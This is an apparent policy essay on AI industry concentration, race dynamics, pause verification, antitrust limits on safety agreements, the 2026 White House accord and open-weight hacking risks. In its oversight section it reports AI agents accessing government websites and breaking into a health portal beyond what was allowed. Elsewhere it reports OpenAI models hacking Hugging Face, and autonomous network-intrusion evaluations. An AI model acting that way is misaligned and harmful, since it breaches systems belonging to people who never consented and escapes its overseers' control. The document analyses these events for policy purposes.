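The size of the gap between rivals can matter as much as their number. Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled competition between great powers in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When leadership is very valuable, this bargain prevents a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. The follower's threat to resume racing gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. If the same reasoning applies to companies, a licensing system that left followers far behind could make it harder for them to bargain with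 the leader.

### Release dates and ordinary errors

Competition can make firms release a product too early or too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it privately first. The first to release gains a larger market share. If the system is unsafe, it may cause great harm to society, and the firm bears only part of that harm.

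A strong advantage from being first can push both firms to release earlier than is in their joint interest. This is more likely when their technologies are more alike, because a firm whose own system is safe can then expect to compete with another safe system. Sometimes each firm rushes only because it expects the other to, which the economists compare to the fear of missing out. Firms may also wait too long if private tests reveal little, because each would prefer its rival to release first and take the risk of finding out whether the technology is dangerous. The economists call this "insufficient entry", meaning too few early releases, not too few companies.

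As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the usual problem changes from firms releasing too early to firms waiting too long. At still higher probabilities, neither firm releases early, with or without competition. A release licence would address premature release, but it could make excessive waiting worse if the regulator demanded evidence that only use by real customers could provide. The economists favour direct regulation where liability and other measures can't prevent premature release. They assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and stop the harm, so their argument for learning from early releases doesn't apply to open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn.

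Callander worries that regulation leads newcomers to copy the incumbents' technical approach, and the finding by Choi and his co-authors about similar technologies adds to that worry. If licensing standards had that effect, they could increase the pressure to release models too early, which the licence was meant to control. A regulator could reduce this risk by testing what a model can do, without requiring a particular safety method.

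Competition can increase spending on preventing everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* gives the example of travel agencies that all use chatbots built on one provider's language model. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice damages its agency's reputation. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. The provider may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit of its safety work.

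The paper excludes catastrophic risks, and its result depends on careless firms losing money to careful ones. A careful firm would gain no such advantage from a catastrophe that destroyed the whole industry. The number of travel agencies is also different from the number of frontier developers, since the paper's main model has only one provider.

### An experiment with pairs of volunteers

Most evidence about races comes from mathematical models, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with people. Volunteers recruited online played two-person races, and the analysis covered 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds,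 after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

The winner received a prize worth £2, plus smaller payments for each round. Every unsafe choice increased the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. For players who always chose the unsafe option, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on their group.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Average share of unsafe choices |
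|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would act more safely at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The two higher-risk groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose the unsafe option more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

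Opponents' behaviour was more strongly associated with players' choices. After an opponent had made an unsafe choice, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high (a coefficient of 0.863 in log-odds). A player who would otherwise choose the unsafe option half the time would then choose it about 70 percent of the time. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so it needs confirmation. A supplementary analysis that allowed for general differences between pairs found a much smaller effect, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

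The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often after both players had acted safely, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the main analysis.

Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether a third or fourth competitor makes people less careful. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the catastrophe in most race models destroys everyone's profits. The prizes were also small, and a company's managers might behave differently with billions of dollars at stake.

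*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the same game to more than two companies, but used language models as the players. It found that the models followed more extreme strategies than people did, so their choices are a poor substitute for human ones. A better test would assign some volunteers to pairs and others to groups of four, and make one player's accident wipe out everyone's earnings. If the larger groups took more risks, that would be the first direct evidence from human behaviour that fewer competitors make a race safer.

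## Whether fewer developers are easier to oversee and restrain

In 2023 Sam Altman told senators that with few developers, the authorities would have fewer to watch. Much of the case for tolerating a concentrated industry depends on that idea. Models of the AI race mostly leave out an inspector who could stop it.

A government could station a permanent team inside each of five companies, but with 50 it would have to rely on paperwork and occasional visits. Five chief executives can negotiate in one room, and fewer companies could break any agreement they reached. If each company independently had a 10 percent chance of cheating, the chance that none cheated would be 59 percent with five companies and 12 percent with 20. Thieves would also have fewer places to steal model weights from. Critics who argue that licensing would reduce the number of developers have to count these benefits too,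 to the extent that they are real.

### What it takes to verify a slowdown

A pause is hard to check because inspectors have to establish that something isn't happening. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) sets out the institute's conditions. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

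The number of developers matters most if they have to check each other. If each developer inspected every other, five developers would need 20 inspections and ten would need 90. With one shared inspector, they would need only five and ten. A competent shared inspector would therefore remove much of the advantage of having few developers.

Some of the work hardly depends on the number of developers at all.

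| Task | What makes the task larger |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and measuring electricity use | More chips and data centres |
| Checking what the chips are computing | More chips, and more kinds of work on them |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | More models |
| Interviewing staff and reviewing research plans | More developers and more staff |
| Negotiating terms and settling disputes | More developers and more countries |
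| Searching for secret projects | More places to hide chips |

At the chip speed assumed earlier for compliance costs, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips for 90 days. The five leading US developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million such chips in December 2025, so an inspector would have to detect a forbidden run using about half a percent of them. Merging the five companies would not change that percentage. It might make cheating easier to hide, because a run takes up a smaller share of a larger company's chips. The same run would use 5 percent of SpaceXAI's chips but less than 2 percent of OpenAI's.

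Inspectors would also have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted use of a model to serve customers. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult, because a model in training spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for a paying user. Secret training also becomes harder to find as algorithms improve, because it needs fewer chips. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a secret run that needs 32,000 chips now would need about 5,300 a year later.

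In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat it. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly are more confident that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. Both approaches depend on access to chips and people, which an inspector could have at ten companies as well as at five.

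An American licence also can't reduce the number of foreign developers. The Chinese company Moonshot was about three months behind the leaders in early December, so a six-month pause that it didn't join could put it ahead. A useful agreement would have to include Chinese companies, and probably their government, however few developers remained in the United States.

### The White House Accord

The best test so far of restraint by a small group began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company undertook to do four things:

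1. Set up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. Give staff the authority to stop models from breaking into computer systems.
3. Hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. Have an independent committee of its board review the internal and external reports.

The steps are voluntary, though the accord leaves open making them law later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", promised to appoint someone to oversee it, and suggested a committee of about ten people. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of consequences for breaking the agreement but named none, and that no public authority receives the audit reports.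 A company that broke its public promise might still face a claim under existing law that it had deceived customers.

None of the four steps limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Gan's model predicts no slowdown from the accord. Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle the growth" of the technology, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies could already hold back products on their own, as OpenAI did the day before when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

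The audits may also vary in quality. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, notes that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, she gives the example of a firm judging controls it helped a developer design. An auditor could also agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, and customers might take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. Schellman sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord's terms clearly leave these points undefined.

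Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was only a beginning.

Having only six signatories surely made the agreement easier to reach. But the companies had already taken or promised some of the same measures, so signing was a small concession. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, Google and Meta signed, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not. An inspector would need those three companies' records to see what customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were running. There were also few frontier developers in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute,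 a non-profit group, asked laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. No laboratory paused, although tens of thousands of people signed the institute's letter.

### Whether competitors may lawfully agree to pause

A stricter accord could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

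Felstead shows how the legal risk depends on a scheme's design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and notifies its competitors, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but no company can be sure the others will follow. A formal contract gives that assurance but carries the highest risk. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

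The features that make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement existed. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, because they fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company would still risk years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials approve the pause.

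The law's suspicion has a sound economic basis, because the conditions that help a few firms keep a pause also help them fix prices. Suppose that *n* equal firms share a monopoly profit. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit for one year, after which the agreement collapses and competition eliminates everyone's profit. If a firm values next year's profit at a fraction *δ* of this year's, its share is worth 1/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) years of the whole profit. It keeps to the agreement when that is at least one year, or

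*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten, so small groups can sustain agreements that larger ones can't. A pause in AI development would be more fragile than this example if a developer could gain a permanent lead by cheating once, because it would then have no later retaliation to fear.

### Proposed safe harbours

Antitrust reforms could distinguish safety agreements from ordinary collusion. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which has courts judge joint research under the more lenient rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for pauses that are tied to a specific danger, limited in time, and subject to outside review. Congress could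 also copy the antitrust exemption in a 2015 law on sharing information about cybersecurity threats. A similar exemption for AI would protect exchanges of safety research more clearly than it would protect a pause.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a safety agreement. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a particular plan. Neither the guidelines nor a letter would bind private plaintiffs.

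A statute that required developers to stop at a set threshold would remove most of the problem, because developers who stop to obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead saw no sign of such a statute in June. The SAFE AI draft has since proposed letting a regulator limit the growth of capabilities, which would make the restraint public and open to challenge in court. Critics of licensing who fear cartels have a reason to prefer a public rule to a private agreement among leading developers.

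Milder cooperation is less risky and could help smaller developers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives as examples sharing accident reports, testing each other's models and pooling computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already on sale. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may have kept them from going further.

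### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing shows how a safety measure can favour the companies it includes. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Through the project, Anthropic gave access to a consortium of more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. They could use the model only to find and fix flaws in important software, and they shared what they learned.

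Madhavi Singh warned in the economics publication ProMarket that the consortium could become "a front for an illegal cartel". Exchanging technical data can break antitrust law even if nobody fixes prices. A court might also see the consortium as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders. Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors could secure theirs, and CrowdStrike gained a tool that smaller security firms lacked. The members' shared practices might later become industry standards that newcomers struggled to meet. Singh also found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies maintained critical infrastructure, since Meta and Oracle were absent.

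The warning describes a risk but includes no evidence of collusion. Giving everyone access to Mythos at once would have let attackers use it before anyone had repaired the flaws, so some companies had to go first. Singh recalls that OpenAI once held back GPT-2, an early language model, over harms that did not appear on the scale it feared. That comparison is weak because Mythos had already found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system.

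Singh's remedy is a business review by the Justice Department, which could limit what members exchange, how long they keep exclusive access and what they may use the model for. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly reviewed joint plans by medical suppliers. The department could also ask for published admission criteria, so that a small browser company with many users could apply. The model's owner would still choose most members, and would have more freedom in choosing them if it had no close competitor.

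### Depending on the companies under supervision

A regulator of five companies has few sources of information about frontier AI other than those companies. Callander's work suggests that officials learn more easily in a less competitive market, but they learn from the companies they are supposed to judge. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg said the industry's leaders had drafted the accord's principles. Trump defended self-policing partly by saying that outsiders would find such complex models hard to examine. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been meeting since July to create their own standards body, which they plan to launch by early 2027. It would, among other tasks, decide how companies report incidents.

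OpenAI's recent record shows why outside checks matter. Its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026. Görgen writes that the company didn't notice and that Transluce, an independent research laboratory, discovered the access. Another agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. It then left the case out of a list of incidents it published days later.

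Transluce is not a competing developer, so this evidence supports having independent researchers more than having a larger number of companies. Competition can still help, and Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought note on a single Western project lists ways it could raise safety standards: companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. These incentives would disappear in an industry with one developer, but most would remain with four.

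A company may also become too important to punish. In 2005 US prosecutors agreed not to take the accounting firm KPMG to trial over illegal tax shelters if it paid $456 million and changed its conduct. The prosecution of Arthur Andersen had already destroyed one large auditor and left only four, and many observers thought the government feared being left with three. A government that ran its offices and cyber defences on one developer's models would face a similar choice if that developer broke the law.

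Suppose that breaking a rule gains a company *G*, inspectors detect a violation with probability *q*, and the government then imposes the penalty *S* with probability *u*. The rule deters the company only if

*G* < *q* × *u* × *S*.

Suppose a company would gain $500 million by cheating, the penalty is $2 billion, and the chance of detection is 80 percent. If the government is 90 percent likely to impose the penalty after detection, the expected cost is $1.44 billion and the company complies. If the company is so important that this likelihood falls to 20 percent, the expected cost is $320 million and the company profits by cheating. Even perfect detection would raise the expected cost only to $400 million. A smaller penalty could then work better. If officials were 90 percent likely to impose an $800 million penalty, the expected cost with 80 percent detection would be $576 million, which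 exceeds the gain.

The June export controls show that the US government was willing to take a leading developer's best models off the market. But it let selected organizations use Mythos again four days before it lifted the controls completely, which shows how it might hesitate. Officials could more credibly threaten to suspend one product, or to bar a company from training its next model, than to close the company, because either step would disrupt customers less.

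### Protecting model weights

The argument for fewer developers looks simplest for security. If five developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of having their model weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 percent. Having only one developer, with the same 10 percent chance, would cut that risk by about three-quarters. That developer would also have more money for security than any of the five, and would probably get help from government experts.

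Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before it had finished its defences. In the example, concentration stops helping if those attacks raise the chance of theft from 10 to 41 percent. A project that combined the staff and buildings of five companies would also leave thieves many of the same people to bribe and buildings to break into, and it could be harder to defend if it grew larger than the separate projects put together. Merging the companies wouldn't reduce customer demand either, so copies of the weights would still be needed in many data centres.

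They think the overall effect on theft is unclear. A single, better-defended project would probably keep out criminals and weaker states, but China has the resources to attack it and would have a stronger motive. A thief who succeeded would also get the best model in the West, whereas one who robbed one of five companies might get the third best. Concentration may therefore do more to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to protect an American lead.

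The government could instead provide strong security to several developers or require it through their licences. A licence requirement would make the cost of defending against a foreign intelligence service a barrier to entry, but public funding for shared security tools would lower that barrier.

### Independence, access and sanctions

Having fewer developers helps most when an inspector has few experts and needs to know each company well. An inspector that lacks independence gains little from having fewer companies to visit, because each company then supplies a larger share of its information, money and future jobs. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) argues that audits produce information but need someone else to act on it. How much they help depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods, and on policies that secure all three.

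The accord provides for an independent auditor without defining one, leaves the auditor's access to negotiation with each company, and has no sanctions. Adding a signatory to the current six, or losing one, would barely change how well it restrains companies. A law would restrain six companies better than the present terms would restrain three if it sent audit reports to a public authority, guaranteed inspectors access to internal models and chip records, and set penalties that officials would actually use.

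Such a law would also weaken the case for keeping the industry small. If a resident inspection team cost $50 million a year, supervising one more developer would cost a tenth of a percent of OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026. Finding enough qualified inspectors would be harder than paying them, and a regulator might need years to train a team. Until then, supervising five companies properly could be safer than supervising ten badly, but hiring inspectors quickly would be a better response to the shortage than permanently excluding more companies.

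## Evidence on the dangers of wide diffusion

Supporters of licensing argue that spreading powerful AI to avoid concentration carries a catastrophic risk of its own, because inspectors can visit a handful of companies but not everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. The evidence of misuse is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, though the worst biological attack could do far more harm.

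### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model can reach a billion people without anyone publishing its weights. A company that sells access runs the model on its own servers, so it can see what customers ask for. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why publishing the weights makes most of a company's safeguards unworkable.

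| Safeguard | Access through a company | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Users may get around it but can't remove it | Anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily |
| Monitoring and filtering | The company can apply both to every request | They work only if the person running the model wants them |
| Banning abusive users | Possible | Impossible |
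| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible, because copies remain |

The open-weight models that AISI tested did little to block misuse. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but its refusals did not stop the testers.

Company safeguards also fail. Lawfare describes one hacker who used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to help break into at least 14 companies. Criminals can also buy access from illegal resellers. Open weights should therefore be compared with a service whose controls are imperfect, although a company that discovers a customer misusing its model can still cut them off.

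### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the strongest evidence so far of what an AI model can do to a computer network without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

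Twelve successes in a row are hard to explain by luck. If the runs were independent and the true success rate were below 78 percent, the chance of such a streak would be less than 5 percent. The test conditions give more reason for caution. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from hacking, so the result doesn't show what a customer could do with the public version.

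If someone published comparable weights, attackers could switch off the safeguards themselves. They would still have to get past any security staff, and without the accidental head start. But many small companies have nobody watching their networks at night, and their defences are probably weaker than Zero Energy's. Attackers can also accept a low success rate if each attempt is cheap. At an assumed $200 a run, attacking 1,000 companies would cost $200,000, and a 1 percent success rate would mean ten break-ins.

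The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult class. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. One way to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

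### How soon comparable weights could be public

By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the leaders in general ability on 3 December, but the lag in hacking is longer. In July, AISI put the hacking lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. That is at the top of AISI's July range, so it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

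AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

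GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between March and June 2027. But AISI warns that it can't predict from its estimate whether open-weight developers will match the large jumps that closed models have made since April.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a model that can't get past one obstacle will usually fail there again, and repeated failures may alert the target.

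### Attacks so far

For most of 2026, AI appeared to be helping people repair software faster than it increased attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 22 September 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing repairs at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still saw no such rise in early November, when *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a month.

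Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency largely blamed the wide availability of automated hacking tools, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these tools, which was reportedly used in an October breach at the European Commission.

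This is good evidence that wide access is already causing harm, though far from catastrophic harm. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said ordinary security practices could have prevented nearly everything it saw. The tools are also easy to detect for now. Because the agency does not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, nobody can tell how many would have happened if every developer had kept its weights private.

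### The marginal risk test

The marginal risk test asks how much danger a model adds to that from tools people already have, such as search engines, textbooks and older models. Suppose that without the model *N*₀ people would attempt an attack and each would succeed with probability *p*₀. With the model, the figures are *N*₁ and *p*₁. If a successful attack does harm *L* on average, then

marginal risk = (*N*₁*p*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀) × *L*.

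Most experiments measure only the success rate of attempted attacks, so they can miss the effect of a model that makes more people willing to try. For example, if 1,000 people attempt an attack and 1 percent succeed, there are 10 successes. A model that raises the success rate to 1.4 percent adds four. If it also doubles the number of people who try, it adds 18 in total.

The largest such experiment in a biology laboratory found that access to AI had little effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience in summer 2025. About half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models, so the trial measured what AI added to internet access. Over eight weeks, the volunteers attempted tasks that represent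 the steps of making a virus, using one that does not cause disease.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Forecasters had expected AI to raise the success rate from 12 to 27 percent. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further, with a higher proportion reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

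The trial makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The volunteers also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Their models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous questions, so the conditions resembled the use of open weights. But open-weight models are probably now more capable than those 2025 models, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of publishing today's best models.

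The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues' result suggests those safeguards may have had little to prevent at the time, as does Guha and colleagues' earlier comparison of chatbots with Wikipedia. But a company cannot determine from either study whether it can safely remove the safeguards from its next model.

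The result of the marginal risk test also depends on what a new model is compared with. If five successive models each make an attack 20 percent more likely to succeed, each release looks like a small change, but together they raise the success rate to about 2.5 times its original level. Comparing every model with the tools of 2022 would show this total, but it would exaggerate the benefit of blocking the fifth model, because the first four would still be available. A regulator deciding on one release therefore needs a comparison with the models already available, while a legislature deciding whether to permit open weights in general needs the comparison with 2022.

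The danger added by releasing a model also depends on what foreign companies have already released. Once the Chinese company Moonshot has published a model, an equally capable American one adds little danger, and refusing it a licence would mainly send users to Moonshot's. This argument doesn't apply to an American model that is well ahead of everything already public.

### What wide access is good for

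Defenders sometimes need a model without a company's restrictions. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security staff tried to analyse the evidence with commercial models, but the models' safeguards kept blocking them. Radware's *Cyberthreats Reach the Automated Tipping Point* reports that the staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. An AI company could reduce this problem by giving known defenders a less restricted version in advance, but a small organization in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply for one.

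Many other gains for defenders require access to a capable model but not published weights. UK Government teams used frontier models in weekly sessions to look for flaws in public government code. In a similar two-week exercise, AISI found and fixed an error in its own cloud system that would have let attackers impersonate other users.

Some safety research requires access to model weights, including part of AISI's work. Releasing weights prevents a developer from recalling a dangerous model, but it also lets users keep a model that its supplier withdraws. That would have protected foreign customers in June, when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and licenses them so that the recordings stay with the communities that made them. East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a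 model that runs on their phones without a signal. These models are far from the frontier, so a licensing requirement limited to frontier models would not affect them.

Jeremy Howard's concern about power is harder to meet with small models, because he wants the public to have what the powerful have. Open-weight models that trail the leading ones by a few months let outsiders check companies' claims about AI and build on the technology without permission. They offer much less protection if the gap widens, or if only large companies can afford to run them at scale. Publishing weights also falls short of the complete exchange of research that would calm the race in Gan's model.

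### Whether defence can keep pace

The companies that signed July's open letter expect wide access to help defenders more than attackers, but Amodei disagrees. In hacking, who is right depends on how quickly organizations fix flaws after someone finds them. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers have comparable ones without safeguards.

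If the number of computers exposed to a set of flaws halves every *h* months as their owners install repairs, the share still exposed after a lead of *D* months is 2^(−*D*/*h*).

| Defenders' lead | Exposure halves every month | Exposure halves every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.1% | 10% |
| 7 months | 0.8% | 20% |
| 4 months | 6% | 40% |

Even a four-month lead removes most of the danger if software flaws are patched quickly, but when patching is slow, cutting the lead from seven months to four doubles the number of exposed computers. Patching is often slow. In 2017, for example, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

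Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable. A company that lets an AI model change its live systems also risks shutting down its own operations, whereas an attacker loses little if an attempt fails. The advantage could shift later if software makers use AI to find most flaws before they sell a product, though old equipment that nobody updates would remain vulnerable.

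Biological defences are much slower. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorized about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and producing enough for the world took longer. A lead of four to seven months would have ended before the first authorization. For now, the difficulty of laboratory work provides some protection, as the low success rates in Hong and colleagues' trial show. If AI or automated laboratories removed that difficulty, governments could not quickly deploy a defence to make up for it.

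The case for restricting open weights because of biological risk therefore depends more on how large and permanent the loss could be than on evidence of misuse. Someone who discounts that loss can reasonably see the same trial as a reason to keep publishing weights. Misuse for hacking is already visible, but most of the damage is recoverable and defenders can respond within weeks, so delaying the release of weights is more reasonable than permanently banning it.

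### Staged release

A developer can give defenders a model first and widen access later, as Anthropic began to do with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Some of the flaws the model found were decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, so giving software makers time to fix them had an obvious benefit.

That benefit lasts only until somebody else publishes comparable weights. Suppose an American developer plans to withhold its weights for a year, but a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model after six months. Withholding the American weights for the other six months would protect nobody from attackers who use the Chinese model, and would deny American customers a competing product. Barry's October estimate is that the best open-weight model matches the closed models of March or April, about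 when Mythos Preview appeared. The head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders may therefore be ending.

Delaying a model's release by a fixed period works better against hacking risks than biological ones. If a model could help make a biological weapon, a developer or regulator could tie its publication to specific defences, such as reliable screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This condition might postpone some releases indefinitely, so the rule would need to name the abilities that trigger it. Otherwise, officials could use it against any open model they disliked.

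### A safe harbour for tested models

A safe harbour protects companies from a particular law if they meet set conditions. The leading laboratories want one from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against the theft and distillation of their models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring any laboratory that uses the protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

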